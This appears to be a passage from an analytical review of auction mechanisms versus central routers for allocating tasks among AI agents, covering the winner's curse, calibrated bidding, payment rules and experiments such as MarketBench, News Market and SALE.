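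Fisch and colleagues tested both versions in three domains. The cheap estimate was always a model's average result on the three most similar past questions. The costly one came from a trained language model that read the evidence listed in the second column. The last three columns show the average loss, which combines the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight with the cost of checking.

| Domain and choice | Evidence for the costly estimate | Never check | Check every model | Pandora's Router |
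|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: a small or a larger model | Question and first 20 tokens of the model's reasoning | 0.117 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Factual questions: no search, Wikipedia or the medical database PubMed | Question and any retrieved passages | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| EmbedLLM: more than 100 models | Question alone | 0.393 | 2.356 | 0.386 |

These are averages over a wide range of prices for a check, so the size of the gaps depends on which prices the researchers included. The very large loss for EmbedLLM comes mostly from paying to check every model at the highest prices.

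A simpler rule did almost as well in two domains. It made as many checks as Pandora's Router but used them wherever the initial estimates were closest. Its losses were 0.105 for mathematics, 0.128 for factual questions and 0.389 for EmbedLLM. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the number of checks, which this rule copied from the router.

To test Pandora's Bidder, the researchers let each model in turn decide whether to check and whether to buy the task at a price equal to the highest costly estimate among its rivals. Whatever a check cost, the bidder did about as well as the better of two simple policies, always checking and never checking, on both its own profit and overall welfare.

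When the platform set the price from the rivals' cheap estimates in the tests with factual questions and EmbedLLM, selective checking increased the bidder's profit at most cost levels but reduced welfare.

Two hypothetical cases show how this can happen. In the first, the price is 0.5, but the best rival would produce 0.7. Without a check, the bidder expects to produce 0.45 and would decline the task. A check raises its estimate to 0.6, so it accepts and gains 0.1 before the cost of the check, but welfare falls from 0.7 to 0.6. In the second, the price is 0.8, but the best rival would produce only 0.5. Without a check, the bidder expects to produce 0.82 and would accept. A check lowers its estimate to 0.7, so it declines and avoids a loss of 0.1, but welfare falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

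Accurate prices would prevent both errors, but the platform can't set them without the rivals' costly estimates. The experiment leaves out the cost of those estimates, which selective checking is supposed to reduce. It also lets only one model at a time behave strategically, so it doesn't show what would happen if every agent decided whether to check. Fisch and colleagues suggest that an auction in which the price rises over several rounds might recover some of the lost welfare.

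## What wrong self-assessments do to an auction

Even under a truthful payment rule, honest mistakes can send work to the wrong agent. On the ordinary bug, the mid-priced agent has a surplus of $7.80 and the budget agent $6.75. Suppose only the budget agent misjudges its chance of success, and its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, or $1 on a $10 repair. It wins whenever it overestimates its surplus by more than $1.05, which happens on about 15% of tasks, and each of those wins wastes $1.05. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it wins about 30% of tasks.

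### Why winners are disappointed

Even if agents' errors average zero across all bids, winning bids tend to be overestimates because the auction selects the highest estimate. Suppose five agents would each produce a surplus of exactly $5, and each estimates its surplus with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest of the five errors averages 1.16σ. If σ is $1, the winner expects, on average, to produce a surplus of $6.16 but produces $5.

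*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate tends to overestimate its value, so the problem affects central routers too. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

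In a second-price auction, the winner's profit also depends on the runner-up's error, because the runner-up's bid sets the price. The table shows the averages when all agents are equally good.

| Number of agents | Winner's overestimate | Runner-up's overestimate | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | −0.56σ | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.30σ | −0.30σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.50σ | −0.50σ |
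| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.00σ | −1.00σ |

With five agents and a σ of $1, the winner pays an average of $5.50 for a task worth $5 to it. It expected to gain about 67 cents but loses 50 cents. The buyer collects those 50 cents, so no welfare is lost, but an operator that loses money on its average win will eventually leave or start bidding less than its estimates.

The effect shrinks when one agent is clearly better than the others. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values are σ apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is too high by 0.54σ on average. When they are 2σ apart, these figures are 92% and 0.21σ. Winners therefore overestimate themselves most when competition is close, although close competition also limits the damage from bid shading.

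Errors that all agents share do less harm. If half the variance of each agent's error comes from a misjudgment common to all five, only the other half affects who wins. The winner's average overestimate then falls from 1.16σ to 0.82σ, and its average loss from 0.50σ to 0.35σ. Agents built on the same model may well share errors.

### Estimates that allow for their own errors

The five agents' estimates were unbiased, meaning that for any given true surplus, the estimates average out to that surplus. Estimates are calibrated if, for any given estimate, the true surpluses average out to that estimate. If each of the five agents is known to have a surplus of $5, a calibrated agent ignores its noisy estimate and bids $5.

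More realistically, suppose the agents' true surpluses vary around $5 with a standard deviation of τ. A calibrated agent moves its raw estimate x toward the average and reports

5 + (x − 5) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both $1, an agent with a raw estimate of $7 should report $6, because on average half of the extra $2 is error.

With five such agents, the same one wins whether or not they all make this correction, and its true surplus averages $5.82. Without the correction, the winner expects a surplus of $6.64, pays $5.70 and earns 12 cents. With the correction, it correctly expects $5.82, pays $5.35 and earns 47 cents. If some agents' errors are larger than others', the correction can also change who wins, because it moves noisier estimates further toward the average.

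A calibrated agent isn't disappointed on average when it wins, provided its rivals' estimates contain no further information about its own surplus, because the agent then learns nothing new about the task from winning. As Ben-Haim points out, the remaining difficulty is getting the probabilities that the correction uses. An agent needs a record of earlier work to know τ and σ, and that record becomes outdated when its model or harness changes.

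### When the agents share a difficult task

Rivals' estimates often contain relevant information, because AI agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Suppose a $10 repair is equally likely to be easy or hard, and all five agents will succeed if it is easy and fail if it is hard. Attempts cost almost nothing. Each agent gets a clue about the difficulty that is right 75% of the time, independently of the others' clues. An agent bids $7.50 if its clue points to an easy repair and $2.50 if it points to a hard one.

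Each agent is perfectly calibrated, in that 75% of the repairs on which it bids $7.50 are easy. But the auction selects agents with encouraging clues, and the other agents' clues may be discouraging.

| Clues that point to an easy repair | Probability | Chance of success | Winner pays | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.4% | $2.50 | −$2.46 |
| 1 | 21% | 3.6% | $2.50 | −$2.14 |
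| 2 | 18% | 25% | $7.50 | −$5.00 |
| 3 | 18% | 75% | $7.50 | $0 |
| 4 | 21% | 96.4% | $7.50 | $2.14 |
| 5 | 12% | 99.6% | $7.50 | $2.46 |

The winner loses 88 cents on average. When an agent wins with a bid of $7.50, the repair succeeds only 57% of the time. With two agents, the winner would earn 94 cents on average, because it often pays only $2.50 for a repair that has a 50% chance of succeeding.

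This is the winner's curse in its original sense. Capen and colleagues described it in a 1971 study of oil companies bidding for leases. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Winner's Curse*, that the winner "tends to be the bidder who most overestimates reserves potential".

A bidder can protect itself by working out what its clue would mean if it won, and lowering its bid accordingly. According to *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Robert Wilson worked out such a strategy for first-price auctions in 1969. The right reduction depends on the number of rivals, the quality of their clues and how they bid. Under the second-price rule, an agent can ignore these factors if its information is purely private, but not if the task's difficulty also affects its rivals.

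People make such reductions imperfectly. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares auctions of lotteries in which either the prize or the probability of winning it is unknown but the same for all bidders. Winners overbid in both, but they bid less aggressively and suffered less from the winner's curse when the probability was unknown. That version is closer to the AI case, where the value of a repair is known but its chance of success is not.

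### What payments can and cannot recover

Economists say that values are interdependent when one bidder's information affects what the object is worth to another. The difficulty then goes beyond overbidding, as a case with two agents shows. Agent 1 has inspected a bug, and only it knows which of these situations is real:

| Situation | Agent 1's surplus | Agent 2's surplus | Who should do the repair |
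|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bug, agent 1 has useful notes | $4 | $1 | Agent 1 |
| Easy bug, agent 1 has no notes | $4 | $5 | Agent 2 |

Agent 1 gains $4 from doing the repair in either situation. If the buyer offers it a fixed sum to step aside, it will accept in both situations when the sum is above $4 and in neither when the sum is below $4. Only an offer of exactly $4 allows the right choice in both, because it leaves the agent indifferent, and no single offer can match every surplus agent 1 might have.

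*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2000) proves a general version of this result. If an agent's information has several dimensions, such as the difficulty of the bug and the usefulness of its notes, and some of that information affects other agents, then except in special cases no rule can both be truthful and always choose the best allocation. If each agent's information can be reduced to a single number, an efficient rule can exist, under conditions on how strongly that number affects the agent itself and the others. The theorem assumes that agents' information is statistically independent. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that more is possible when it is correlated, but note that the known schemes that use correlation are unintuitive and may need unlimited payments.

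Payments that depend on results offer a way around the theorem. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that an efficient rule exists if the task is assigned first and the final payments are made only after the agents observe their own gains. In the example, the buyer could promise agent 1 whatever surplus agent 2 actually produces. Agent 1 would then compare $4 with an average of $1 in the first situation and with $5 in the second, and would choose correctly both times. The buyer could recover some of the money through a charge that doesn't depend on agent 1's report.

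*A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* criticizes Mezzetti's original design for assuming that agents report their final payoffs honestly, even though they gain nothing by doing so. This problem matters less for software repairs, where the buyer can run tests instead of asking the agent whether the work succeeded.

In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) apply the idea to tasks that may fail. They object that Porter and colleagues' rule assumes agents can measure their own chances of success accurately. In their example, a company that renders images for films believes its work is good enough, but its customer considers it a failure. Their own rule needs only one round of reports, in which each agent gives its own cost and its opinion of every agent's chances. The buyer combines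 the opinions, for instance as a weighted average, and makes payments depend on the result.

Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) proved in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* that a rule of this type stays truthful only if it combines opinions multilinearly, meaning that the combined probability changes in a straight line as one opinion changes while the others stay fixed. A weighted average satisfies this condition. The calculation behind the table of clues does not, because it multiplies odds. For example, two independent clues that each imply a 75% chance of an easy repair together imply 90%. This kind of rule may therefore not stay truthful if it combines evidence in the statistically correct way.

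Bidders can also adjust for shared difficulty when they should not. *Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications* (Jehiel and Mierendorff, 2023) studies agents whose own clues contain everything relevant to their values, so honest bidding is best under the second-price rule. But newcomers learn from a record that shows past bids and eventual values without the clues behind them. In that record, a rival's high bid tends to accompany a high value for the bidder, because hidden conditions affected both. When clues are positively correlated, newcomers treat the rival's bid as extra evidence and bid too much after good clues and too little after bad ones.

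Experienced bidders don't make this mistake, so two bidders with identical information may bid differently, and the wrong one may win. Jehiel and Mierendorff proved that when both types of bidder take part, no auction in which higher bids improve the chance of winning can be fully efficient. The result holds for almost any pattern of correlation if there are at least three possible values. They mention newcomers that apply machine learning to auction records, which is a natural way to build bidding software for an AI agent.

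### Predicting the buyer's test

The buyer's judgment of the finished work may also be wrong. A faulty repair can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a good one can fail a badly written test. Chen and colleagues designed their auction for this situation. For each agent, they distinguish three probabilities:

- p, the chance that the work really meets the buyer's need
- h, the chance that it passes the buyer's evaluation
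- g, the agent's own estimate of h

Payment depends on the evaluation, so an agent does best by reporting a score of Vg − c instead of Vp − c. The agent is then predicting its evaluation result, and the auction selects the agent with the best expected result.

A lenient test can change which seller wins. In Chen and colleagues' example of five sellers, a logistic function converts the gap between a seller's ability and the task's difficulty into a probability. Suppose the test is lenient by one unit on that scale, so work with a 50% chance of being good has a 73% chance of passing. Seller A's chance of passing rises from 95% to 98%, and seller B's rises from 88% to 95%. Their scores are then $5.84 and $6.25, so B wins, although its true surplus is 44 cents lower than A's. Leniency helps B more because B's chance of passing started further from 100%.

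The buyer's expected gain is H − V(h − p), where H is the runner-up's score. Here it is 5.84 − 1.44 = $4.40, compared with $4.81 under a perfect test. A high H offsets payments for bad work, so strong competition protects the buyer from a lenient test.

The proof that honest scores are best requires

E[verdict | H, the agent's information] = g.

In words, learning the runner-up's score must not change the agent's estimate of its chances. Shared difficulty breaks this condition. Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result for that case. If learning H can change the estimate by at most δ, no dishonest score can improve the agent's expected profit by more than Vδ. In the example with five clues, an agent that bids $7.50 and then learns that all its rivals bid $2.50 should lower its estimate from 75% to 3.6%. Vδ is then $7.14, so the result guarantees very little.

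They also limit how much welfare the two kinds of error can destroy. M_post is the typical size of the test's errors, and M_ante is the typical size of the agents' errors about the test, taking the worst agent. Each is the square root of the error's variance plus the square of its average. If L is the steepest slope of the function that converts ability into probability, the loss is at most

2VL(M_post + M_ante).

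For a logistic function, L is 1/4. With V at $20, as in the example, and both error terms at 0.5, the bound is 2 × 20 × 0.25 × 1 = $10. The best seller's surplus is $5.25, and giving the task to the worst seller would lose only $6.70, so the bound doesn't rule out any choice of seller. It would rule out the 44-cent mistake of choosing B over A only if the two error terms added up to less than 0.044.

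The bound is loose partly because it uses the slope at a 50% chance of success for every seller. At A's 95%, the curve is much flatter, and an error of 0.5 changes the probability by only 2 or 3 percentage points. If the agents' errors run in the opposite direction to the test's, the bound is tighter because it uses only the larger of the two terms. In this example, that gives $5 and guarantees a surplus of only 25 cents.

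Chen and colleagues' simulations with the same sellers are more encouraging than the bound. As the test became noisier, agents that allowed for its errors stayed close to the best result possible with an imperfect test, while agents that ignored them did much worse.

### Six models forecast 93 repairs

MarketBench shows what happens when real models' forecasts determine bids. Fradkin and Krishnan collected forecasts from six models for 93 repairs from SWE-bench Lite, which is related to the benchmark used earlier but easier. The models saw each repair's description and the commands that would test the result. The researchers then compared the forecasts with results from the harness that included an interactive shell.

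In the table, Brier skill is the percentage by which a model's Brier score improves on that of a forecaster who always states the model's average success rate. A negative figure means the model did worse.

| Model | Average forecast | Success rate | Brier skill | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 6.0% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 1.8% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
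| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | −11.1% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −19.5% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −11.1% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −30.5% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The models' success rates differed by about 5 percentage points, but their average forecasts differed by more than 30. Three models had the same success rate, but their forecasts ranged from 63% to 93%. An auction that compared these forecasts would mostly rank the models by confidence.

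All six underestimated their token use. The paper's appendix puts the median forecast at about 19% of actual use. The main text gives 2%, but Fradkin and Krishnan's essay attributes that figure to Gemini alone and puts the overall ratio at 20%.

### Bidding against a secret limit

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned each forecast into a bid in the single-bidder auction described earlier, with a secret limit between $0 and $1 and a $2 fine for failure. The second column below applies the break-even formula, (c + 2(1 − p))/p, to each model's average forecast and leaves out the cost of computing. The other columns show published results, with profits in dollars per task. Perfect knowledge means bidding only on the tasks the model would solve.

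| Model | Bid at average forecast | Auctions won | Profit the model expected | Realized profit | Profit with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.15 | 84.6% | 0.353 | 0.303 | 0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 28.2% | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 29.3% | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 1.02 | 5.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.16 | 5.4% | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.385 |
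| GPT-5-mini | 1.26 | 21.6% | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.375 |

The formula explains most of the differences in how often the models won. A bid of $0.15 is below the limit 85% of the time, which almost exactly matches Gemini's win rate. At its average forecast, GPT-5.2 needs more than $1.16 to break even, but the limit never exceeds $1, so GPT-5.2 can win only on tasks where its forecast is well above its average. GPT-5-mini was even less confident on average but won four times as often, so its forecasts must have varied more from task to task.

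Gemini's realized profit is harder to explain. With a bid of $0.15, it would receive about $0.58 on average for a success and pay a $2 fine for a failure. At a success rate of 80.6%, it should earn 0.806 × 0.58 − 0.194 × 2 = $0.08 per auction won, before subtracting compute costs. The published figure is $0.303 per task, so the simulation may not have charged the fine in full. The win rates are therefore better evidence than the profits.

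Because each model bid alone, the simulation shows how often a model would accept work at a random price, but not the selection effect. An overconfident model accepts too often, and in direct competition Gemini would also take work from other models by bidding low.

### What a record of past results changed

In a second test, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short card about its record before it made its forecast. The card listed the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average forecast, and how far it had underestimated its token use. If the model had attempted at least five other tasks from the same code library, the card also listed its results there. For one repair to the mathematics library SymPy, for example, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it had solved 81.5% of 92 other tasks, after an average forecast of 76.6%. On 21 other SymPy tasks, it had solved 85.7%, after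 an average forecast of 68.0%.

The table shows the results for all six models together.

| | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (actual success rate 79.0%) | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Calibration error, in percentage points | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.169 |
| Brier skill | −10.7% | −2.2% |
| Median token forecast as a share of actual use | 19% | 25% |
| Realized profit per task | $0.085 | $0.082 |
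| Shortfall from perfect knowledge | $0.24 | $0.23 |

The card corrected most of the error in the average forecast and moved work from Gemini to the OpenAI models. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than always stating each model's success rate, and profits hardly changed.

A calculation with the same auction rules, leaving out computing costs, suggests why. An agent that solves 80.6% of tasks and knows only that figure should always bid $0.48. It would win about half the auctions and earn an average of $0.11 per task. An agent that knew which tasks it would solve would earn $0.40. Nearly three quarters of the possible profit therefore depends on knowing which tasks it will solve, though no agent could earn all of that because results vary by chance from run to run.

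The card mainly contained averages. Its figures for each library were a little more specific, but they were the same for an easy SymPy repair and a hard one.

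## Markets and central routers compared in experiments

How much we can learn about bidding from an experiment depends on who forecasts success, who loses money when the forecast is wrong, whether the market and the central router had the same agents and budget, and how much the results would vary on a rerun. Most published comparisons change more than one of these at once, so a market can outperform a router for reasons that have little to do with its bids.

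### The same market, run twice

Fradkin and Krishnan ran a live market on the 50 repairs that all six of their models had attempted. For each repair, every model submitted a price, a probability of success and a time, and a central program assigned the work to the model with the highest score. Each attempt was a single patch, and the model could not run tests. If the first attempt failed, a different model got one more. For comparison, GPT-5.2 made both attempts itself in the same harness.

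The market solved 29 repairs and GPT-5.2 solved 24. Both systems solved 18 of the same repairs, the market alone solved 11, and GPT-5.2 alone solved 6. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in ten.

Even if the gap is real, bidding may not have caused it, because switching models for a second attempt could have the same effect. Suppose a first attempt solves 40% of the repairs. A second attempt that solves 13% of the rest with the same model would bring the total to 48%, which is GPT-5.2's result, while one that solves 30% of the rest with a different model would bring it to 58%, which is the market's result. The 40%, 13% and 30% rates are invented, but they show how a market could solve 29 repairs instead of 24 even if its bids contained no information.

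To separate the effect of bidding from that of the choice of models, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a central router and kept the same six models, time limit and rule on second attempts. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the task descriptions, hints about each model's costs and summaries of each model's reputation, then assigned the work. They also reran the market twice, the second time giving each model a record of its past success rate and overconfidence before it bid.

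| Who chose the model | Models available | Repairs solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, always GPT-5.2 | 1 | 24 |
| Market, original run | 6 | 29 |
| Market, rerun | 6 | 23 |
| Central router | 6 | 27 |
| Market with past records | 6 | 28 |

The two ordinary market runs differed by six repairs under nominally identical conditions. The gaps in the comparisons that matter are smaller: five repairs between the original market and GPT-5.2, four between the router and the market rerun, and five between the rerun and the market with past records. None of these gaps can be distinguished from the variation between two runs of the same system. The ordinary market averaged 26 repairs over its two runs, and the router completed 27 in its only run.

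An experiment would need roughly 400 repairs, rather than 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 percentage points, the size of the gap between the router and the rerun. This estimate assumes that the market and GPT-5.2 would again get different results on about a third of the repairs, as they did on 17 of the 50.

The live market was also a poor test of the payment rules in the theory. Its operator paid for all the computing, so no outside supplier lost money on a bad bid. The score was

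p × (U − ask) − (1 − p) × fine − expected cost,

where U is the value of a repair, set at 90 internal credits, and the fine is ρU(0.5 + p) for a fixed ρ. A more confident model faces a larger fine. But the score multiplies the fine by the model's own stated chance of failure, so for any forecast above 25%, claiming a higher chance always raises the score.

If both models ask for 10 credits, ρ is 1 and computing is free, Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of 93% gives it a score of about 65 credits, while GPT-5.2's average of 63% gives it about 13. Yet the two models were equally successful in the stronger harness. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the rerun's weak result mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and then performed poorly.

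The past records were meant to correct this. Each model had to start from its past success rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and raise its forecast only if the task looked easier than average. The market then produced 28 repairs, compared with 27 for the router, which had seen summaries of the models' reputations. There was thus no visible difference between the market and the router when both had some kind of track record to use.

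The harness mattered more than either. In a diagnostic run, GPT-5.2 solved 35 repairs using OpenAI's Codex with twice the time limit. It used 321.3 million tokens, or about 9.2 million per solved repair, compared with about 0.2 million in the original market. This difference gives a buyer good reason to send only selected tasks to Codex, if anyone can identify them in advance.

### When a second opinion helps

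Krishnan's Strange Loop Canon essay *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports a pilot that compared three arrangements on 15 handwritten tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first, one strong model worked alone. In the second, a hub model split each task among three workers, criticized the combined answer and revised it. In the third, a market, three models bid for each task, a judge assessed the answer, and another model could try if the first one failed.

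| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Reasoning tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Hub | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |

The market's strength was in reasoning, and most of it came from one probability problem, whose correct answer of 10/33 appeared only in the market runs. An average lead of 2 points across five tasks is 10 points in total, the most that one problem can contribute. If the market scored 10 on this problem and the others scored 0, then without it the solo model would lead with an average of 7.7, followed by the hub with 7.2 and the market with 7.0.

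The solo model did better on the coding tasks, winning two of the five outright and tying a third. The market sent most of them to GPT-5.2, and in 4 of its 15 coding runs it assigned the task to no model. Krishnan suggests that a problem with one right answer and several routes to it benefits from independent attempts, while code benefits from one model keeping track of the whole design. This explanation is plausible, but 15 tasks are too few to confirm it.

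The pilot also provides little evidence about routing, because its hub divides, criticizes and reassembles work as well as choosing workers. These extra steps account for much of the $5.33. A cheap router that picked one model per task, with the same judge and the same second attempts, would have been a closer match for the market.

### Bids that come from trained predictors

Larger experiments reduce the noise, but the agents in them often don't forecast their own success. Chen and colleagues tested their error-aware auction on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs for 11 language models. They trained a small neural network for each model to predict, from a numerical summary of the question, whether the model would answer correctly. The bids came from these networks rather than from the models themselves.

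The table compares the auction with the best of five central methods on each dataset. The score is the average quality of answers over a range of spending levels, scaled to 100. In the last column, each bid also reflected the model's results on the ten most similar training questions.

| Dataset | Best central method | Auction | Auction with similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short programs | 77.5 | 80.5 | 82.1 |
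| GSM8K, school mathematics | 65.6 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 78.3 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| Winogrande, language | 79.2 | 79.4 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 89.6 | 89.7 | 89.9 |

The auction came first on all six, but on four its lead was half a point or less, and the published scores have no error ranges. The models are also old, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2 and Llama-70B-chat, and their strengths and prices differ greatly from those of current agents.

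A central router could have used the same 11 networks and chosen the model with the highest predicted surplus. The auction makes the same choice when bids are honest, so the experiment in effect compares Chen and colleagues' predictors with those of the other routers. The similar questions aren't private information either, because anyone with the training data can look them up.

Chen and colleagues also show how much real private knowledge could help. When they gave the true outcome a 20% weight in each forecast, the score rose to 94.3 on MMLU and 99.8 on Winogrande. No agent knows the true outcome in advance, so these figures are an upper bound.

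The auction has a practical advantage when new models are added. As the pool grew from 3 models to 11, the buyer's computing time stayed nearly constant, while a central router took longer because it had to retrain. But each provider still has to build a predictor for its own model, and the buyer has to send every question to every bidder. *Agora* tests its auction, which starts from the agents' own confidence, against a similar set of methods, including a random router, a nearest-neighbor router and cascades.

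In *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026), agents compete in reverse auctions, and a winner can subcontract parts of the job. According to Gemp and colleagues, a single central model estimates the value of the work, and the agents estimate only their own costs. Trivedi and colleagues place the design among the markets that use truthful payment rules. Agents don't have to forecast their own success, but the market relies on their cost forecasts, and Fradkin and Krishnan found that models greatly underestimated their token use. If such a market does better than a planner, the advantage comes from private information about costs, from subcontracting or from the central estimates, not from the agents' knowledge of their own abilities.

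### A market with a central assessor

Gemp and colleagues report one of the largest advantages for a market over a central agent. Their News Market consists of research questions about 1,000 invented corporate and scientific controversies, which no model could have memorized. The evidence is spread over four collections of documents. Two agents compete to search each collection, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones, and a sales agent writes the final answer. The agents trade the unfinished work in a chain of pay-your-bid auctions.

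The central agent could search all four collections and had the same limit of eight steps. Costs in the table are in cents per task.

| System | Model | Correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Market, adjusting bids after wins and losses | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market, bids trained for profit | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.0% | 0.053 |
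| Central agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 |

The market's 25-point lead over the central agent on the same model is too large to be noise, since the standard deviations are below 3 points. The market also came within about 5 points of a central agent on a much stronger model, at a tenth of the cost.

But a central assessor, itself a language model, judged whether each bidder could help, instead of leaving this to the bidders. At each step, it read the question and the evidence so far and rated every agent's usefulness from 0 to 10. Its instructions contained much of the plan. It had to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 while important facts were missing, give high ratings to the collections likely to hold those facts, and rate the sales agent highly only once the evidence was complete.

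An agent's bidding network took only this rating and whether the agent already owned the work as inputs. It learned how much money each rating was worth. This was useful because a rating of 8 may be more reliable for one agent than for another, and an extra search may not earn back its cost. But the network did not receive the question itself, so it could not base a bid on signs in the question that the agent was unusually well suited to it.

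The market had other advantages too. Its bidding networks learned over many tasks, while the central agent followed fixed instructions without training. The market's searchers had specialized prompts, and the market cost almost three times as much per task as the central agent on the same model. A fairer comparison would be with a program that reads the same ratings, trains on the same tasks and calls the agent with the highest predicted value. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 25 points came from the auction.

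The bidding method strongly affected the market's accuracy. The weaker market in the table had the same agents and assessor as the better one, but it trained its bids with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that favors actions with above-average profit. As rivals' bids rose, even a winning bid earned less than the earlier average, so training lowered the bids when it should have raised them. This market's accuracy was 33 points lower than the better one's, and it also did worse than the central agent.

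On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, the lead almost disappeared. The market scored 85.0% and the central agent on the same model scored 84.8%. The market's agents used less computing than the central agent, but the market as a whole, including the assessor, used about eight times as much.

The mathematics test was closer to a fair comparison. Agents bid to draft, check, improve or submit solutions to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Work continued only if some agent valued another round more than submitting. All the agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash with different prompts.

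| Method | Correct answers | Improvements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always one improvement | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always two improvements | 71.8% | 2 |
| Central model decides when to stop | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The published standard errors imply a test of about 1,000 problems, and the auction's 2.2-point lead over the central model is statistically significant. The auction used only slightly more improvements, so extra attempts don't explain the lead. Training might explain it, because the auction's value estimates came from a network that was trained on similar problems and received its inputs from another central assessor. The central model instead followed a prompt that told it to continue if the reviewer had found a genuine error. A trained stopping rule without an auction might have done as well.

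*Economy of Minds* (2026) gives individual bids an even smaller role. Each agent has a fixed bid and a condition for when it may act, and the highest bidder whose condition holds takes the next step. Agents that lose money go bankrupt, and variants of successful agents replace them. *Economy of Minds* reports better results than stronger single models in fields including mathematics, finance and science. An agent's condition can exclude it from a task, but its fixed bid can't reflect how likely it is to succeed on a given task. The market selects good agents over time, much as a central program could by keeping those with the best records.

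### Plans that other agents score

A system called an "auction" can also be a router that gathers better evidence. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, ICML, 2026) presents SALE, a system in which each agent submits a short plan for the task. The agents were four open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

SALE estimates an agent's cost from the length of its plan and the model's price per token. It estimates the plan's value from a statistical measure of how varied its wording is and from scores of 0 to 5 given by all four agents, including the plan's author. A formula with weights tuned on training tasks picks the plan with the best combination of cost and value. Agents cheaper than this provisional winner can then study winning and losing plans from similar tasks and submit a better plan, and only the final winner does the work.

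This cut use of the largest model by 53% and cost by 35% on average. The next table shows the results for web research and coding, with prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Method | Research: correct | Price | Coding: correct | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent alone | 63.8% | 0.36 | 58.4% | 0.36 |
| Router using similar past tasks | 62.4% | 0.32 | 50.1% | 0.11 |
| Router predicting cost and accuracy | 61.3% | 0.28 | 57.1% | 0.31 |
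| Router predicting the best model | 63.0% | 0.33 | 58.4% | 0.36 |
| Cascade with a trained judge | 61.0% | 0.51 | 50.4% | 0.57 |
| SALE without past plans | 66.4% | 0.24 | 59.9% | 0.27 |
| SALE | 67.3% | 0.21 | 61.1% | 0.27 |

SALE's figures are averages over five random task orders, because its stock of past plans grows as it works. Its gains over the largest agent are modest but statistically significant. The cost figures are average prices per token rather than total costs per task, so the saving is smaller where the small agents need more tokens, which Alazraki and colleagues found mainly on easy tasks.

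SALE and the routers used the same four models, and the routers were trained on the same tasks that SALE used to tune its weights. The important difference is that the three routers read only the task description, while SALE also read the plans. Writing and scoring the plans took less than 1% of the computing on average. The cascade did badly because it could need several long runs and relied on a trained judge to decide when to stop.

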